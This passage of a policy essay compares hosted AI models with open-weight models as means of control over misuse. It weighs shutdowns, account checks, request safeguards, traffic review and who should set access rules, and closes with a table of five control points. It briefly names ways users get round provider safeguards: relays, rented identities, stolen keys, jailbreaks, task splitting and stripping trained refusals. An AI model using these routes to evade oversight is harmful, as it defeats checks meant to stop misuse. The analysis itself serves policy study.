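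The suspension stopped use of the models, and it would have cut off a relay's customers and a thief with a stolen key just as effectively. A complete shutdown is hard to evade because the provider doesn't need to identify anyone, but for the same reason it can't spare honest users. It also can't take back answers that people already have, or stop them from switching to another model. The Commerce Department had no comparable way to switch off GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released the same month.

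### Who gets to decide

Some people object to hosting even where it works, because it gives a few companies power over everyone else. Kapoor and colleagues see benefits in open models because they let more people decide what a model should and shouldn't do, and may make the market less dependent on a few companies. Shevlane answered that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access. A government set such a rule for Fable, but it didn't publish its evidence, and people around the world lost access to the model without a hearing. Anthropic says governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

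Hosting also makes surveillance easier, as Anthropic's 30-day storage rule for Fable shows. Someone who runs a model on their own computer leaves no such record with a provider, which protects journalists' research and ransomware gangs' plans equally.

The complaints that central control is too weak and that it is too powerful are compatible because they concern different people. Someone determined enough can rent an account or use a relay, while most customers accept the rules. Tighter controls can therefore restrict ordinary users a great deal and still miss many of the people they are meant to stop.

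The government's power over hosted models may also push customers away from them. *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, by Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini for the security company Hacktron, gives two reasons for testing open-weight models: a hosted model may become subject to export controls, or its provider may restrict security work without telling anyone. In the paper's test, eight models looked for 15 flaws that a web app's developers had already fixed. The open-weight models still did worse than the best hosted ones, but the paper calls the gap narrow.

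Most people can't run the largest models themselves and would have to use a company with the necessary equipment, so publishing weights spreads power less evenly than it might seem. But they can choose among several such companies, and if one closes their account, they can use the same model through another. Claude customers have no such choice when Anthropic withdraws it, even if they use it through Amazon or Google.

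### The controls compared

The table compares a hosted model, taking evasion into account, with an open-weight model that people run on their own machines, at each of the five points where a provider can step in.

| Point of control | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Who may open an account | Weakened by relays, rented identities and stolen keys | Doesn't exist |
| What an account may do | Mostly survives, if approved users don't share their access | Doesn't exist, though the developer can leave out an ability before publishing |
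| Individual requests | Weakened by jailbreaks and task splitting, but the provider can improve its safeguards | Trained refusals exist until someone removes them, and classifiers run only if the user wants them |
| Review of stored traffic | Weakened by relays, zero data retention and the use of several providers | Doesn't exist |
| Cutting off access | Bans on individuals are weakened, but a complete shutdown survives | Doesn't exist, because the developer can't recall copies |

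Hosting gives more control than publishing weights in every row, but the size of the advantage varies. An identity check that costs $20 to get around gives a provider only a small advantage over a developer with no accounts to check. Restricting what an account may do gives the provider a much larger advantage. A relay in Shenzhen can sell Fable with all its safeguards still in place, but it can't sell Mythos unless someone with access shares it.

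A company that hosts an open-weight model can check users' accounts, review their requests and ban them. But a banned user can run the same model through another company or, with enough equipment, at home. Outside hosted services, control depends on licences, users' hardware and the law, as *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes about image models. A licence won't deter someone who already plans to commit fraud.

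A developer can decide separately for each model whether to host it or publish its weights. It could host a new model first and publish the weights once open-weight models of similar ability exist, when doing so would add little risk. People who want to study or adapt the model would have to wait, and they would depend on the developer to publish the weights as promised. But hosting first lets the developer see how dangerous the model is before deciding whether to release weights it can't take back.
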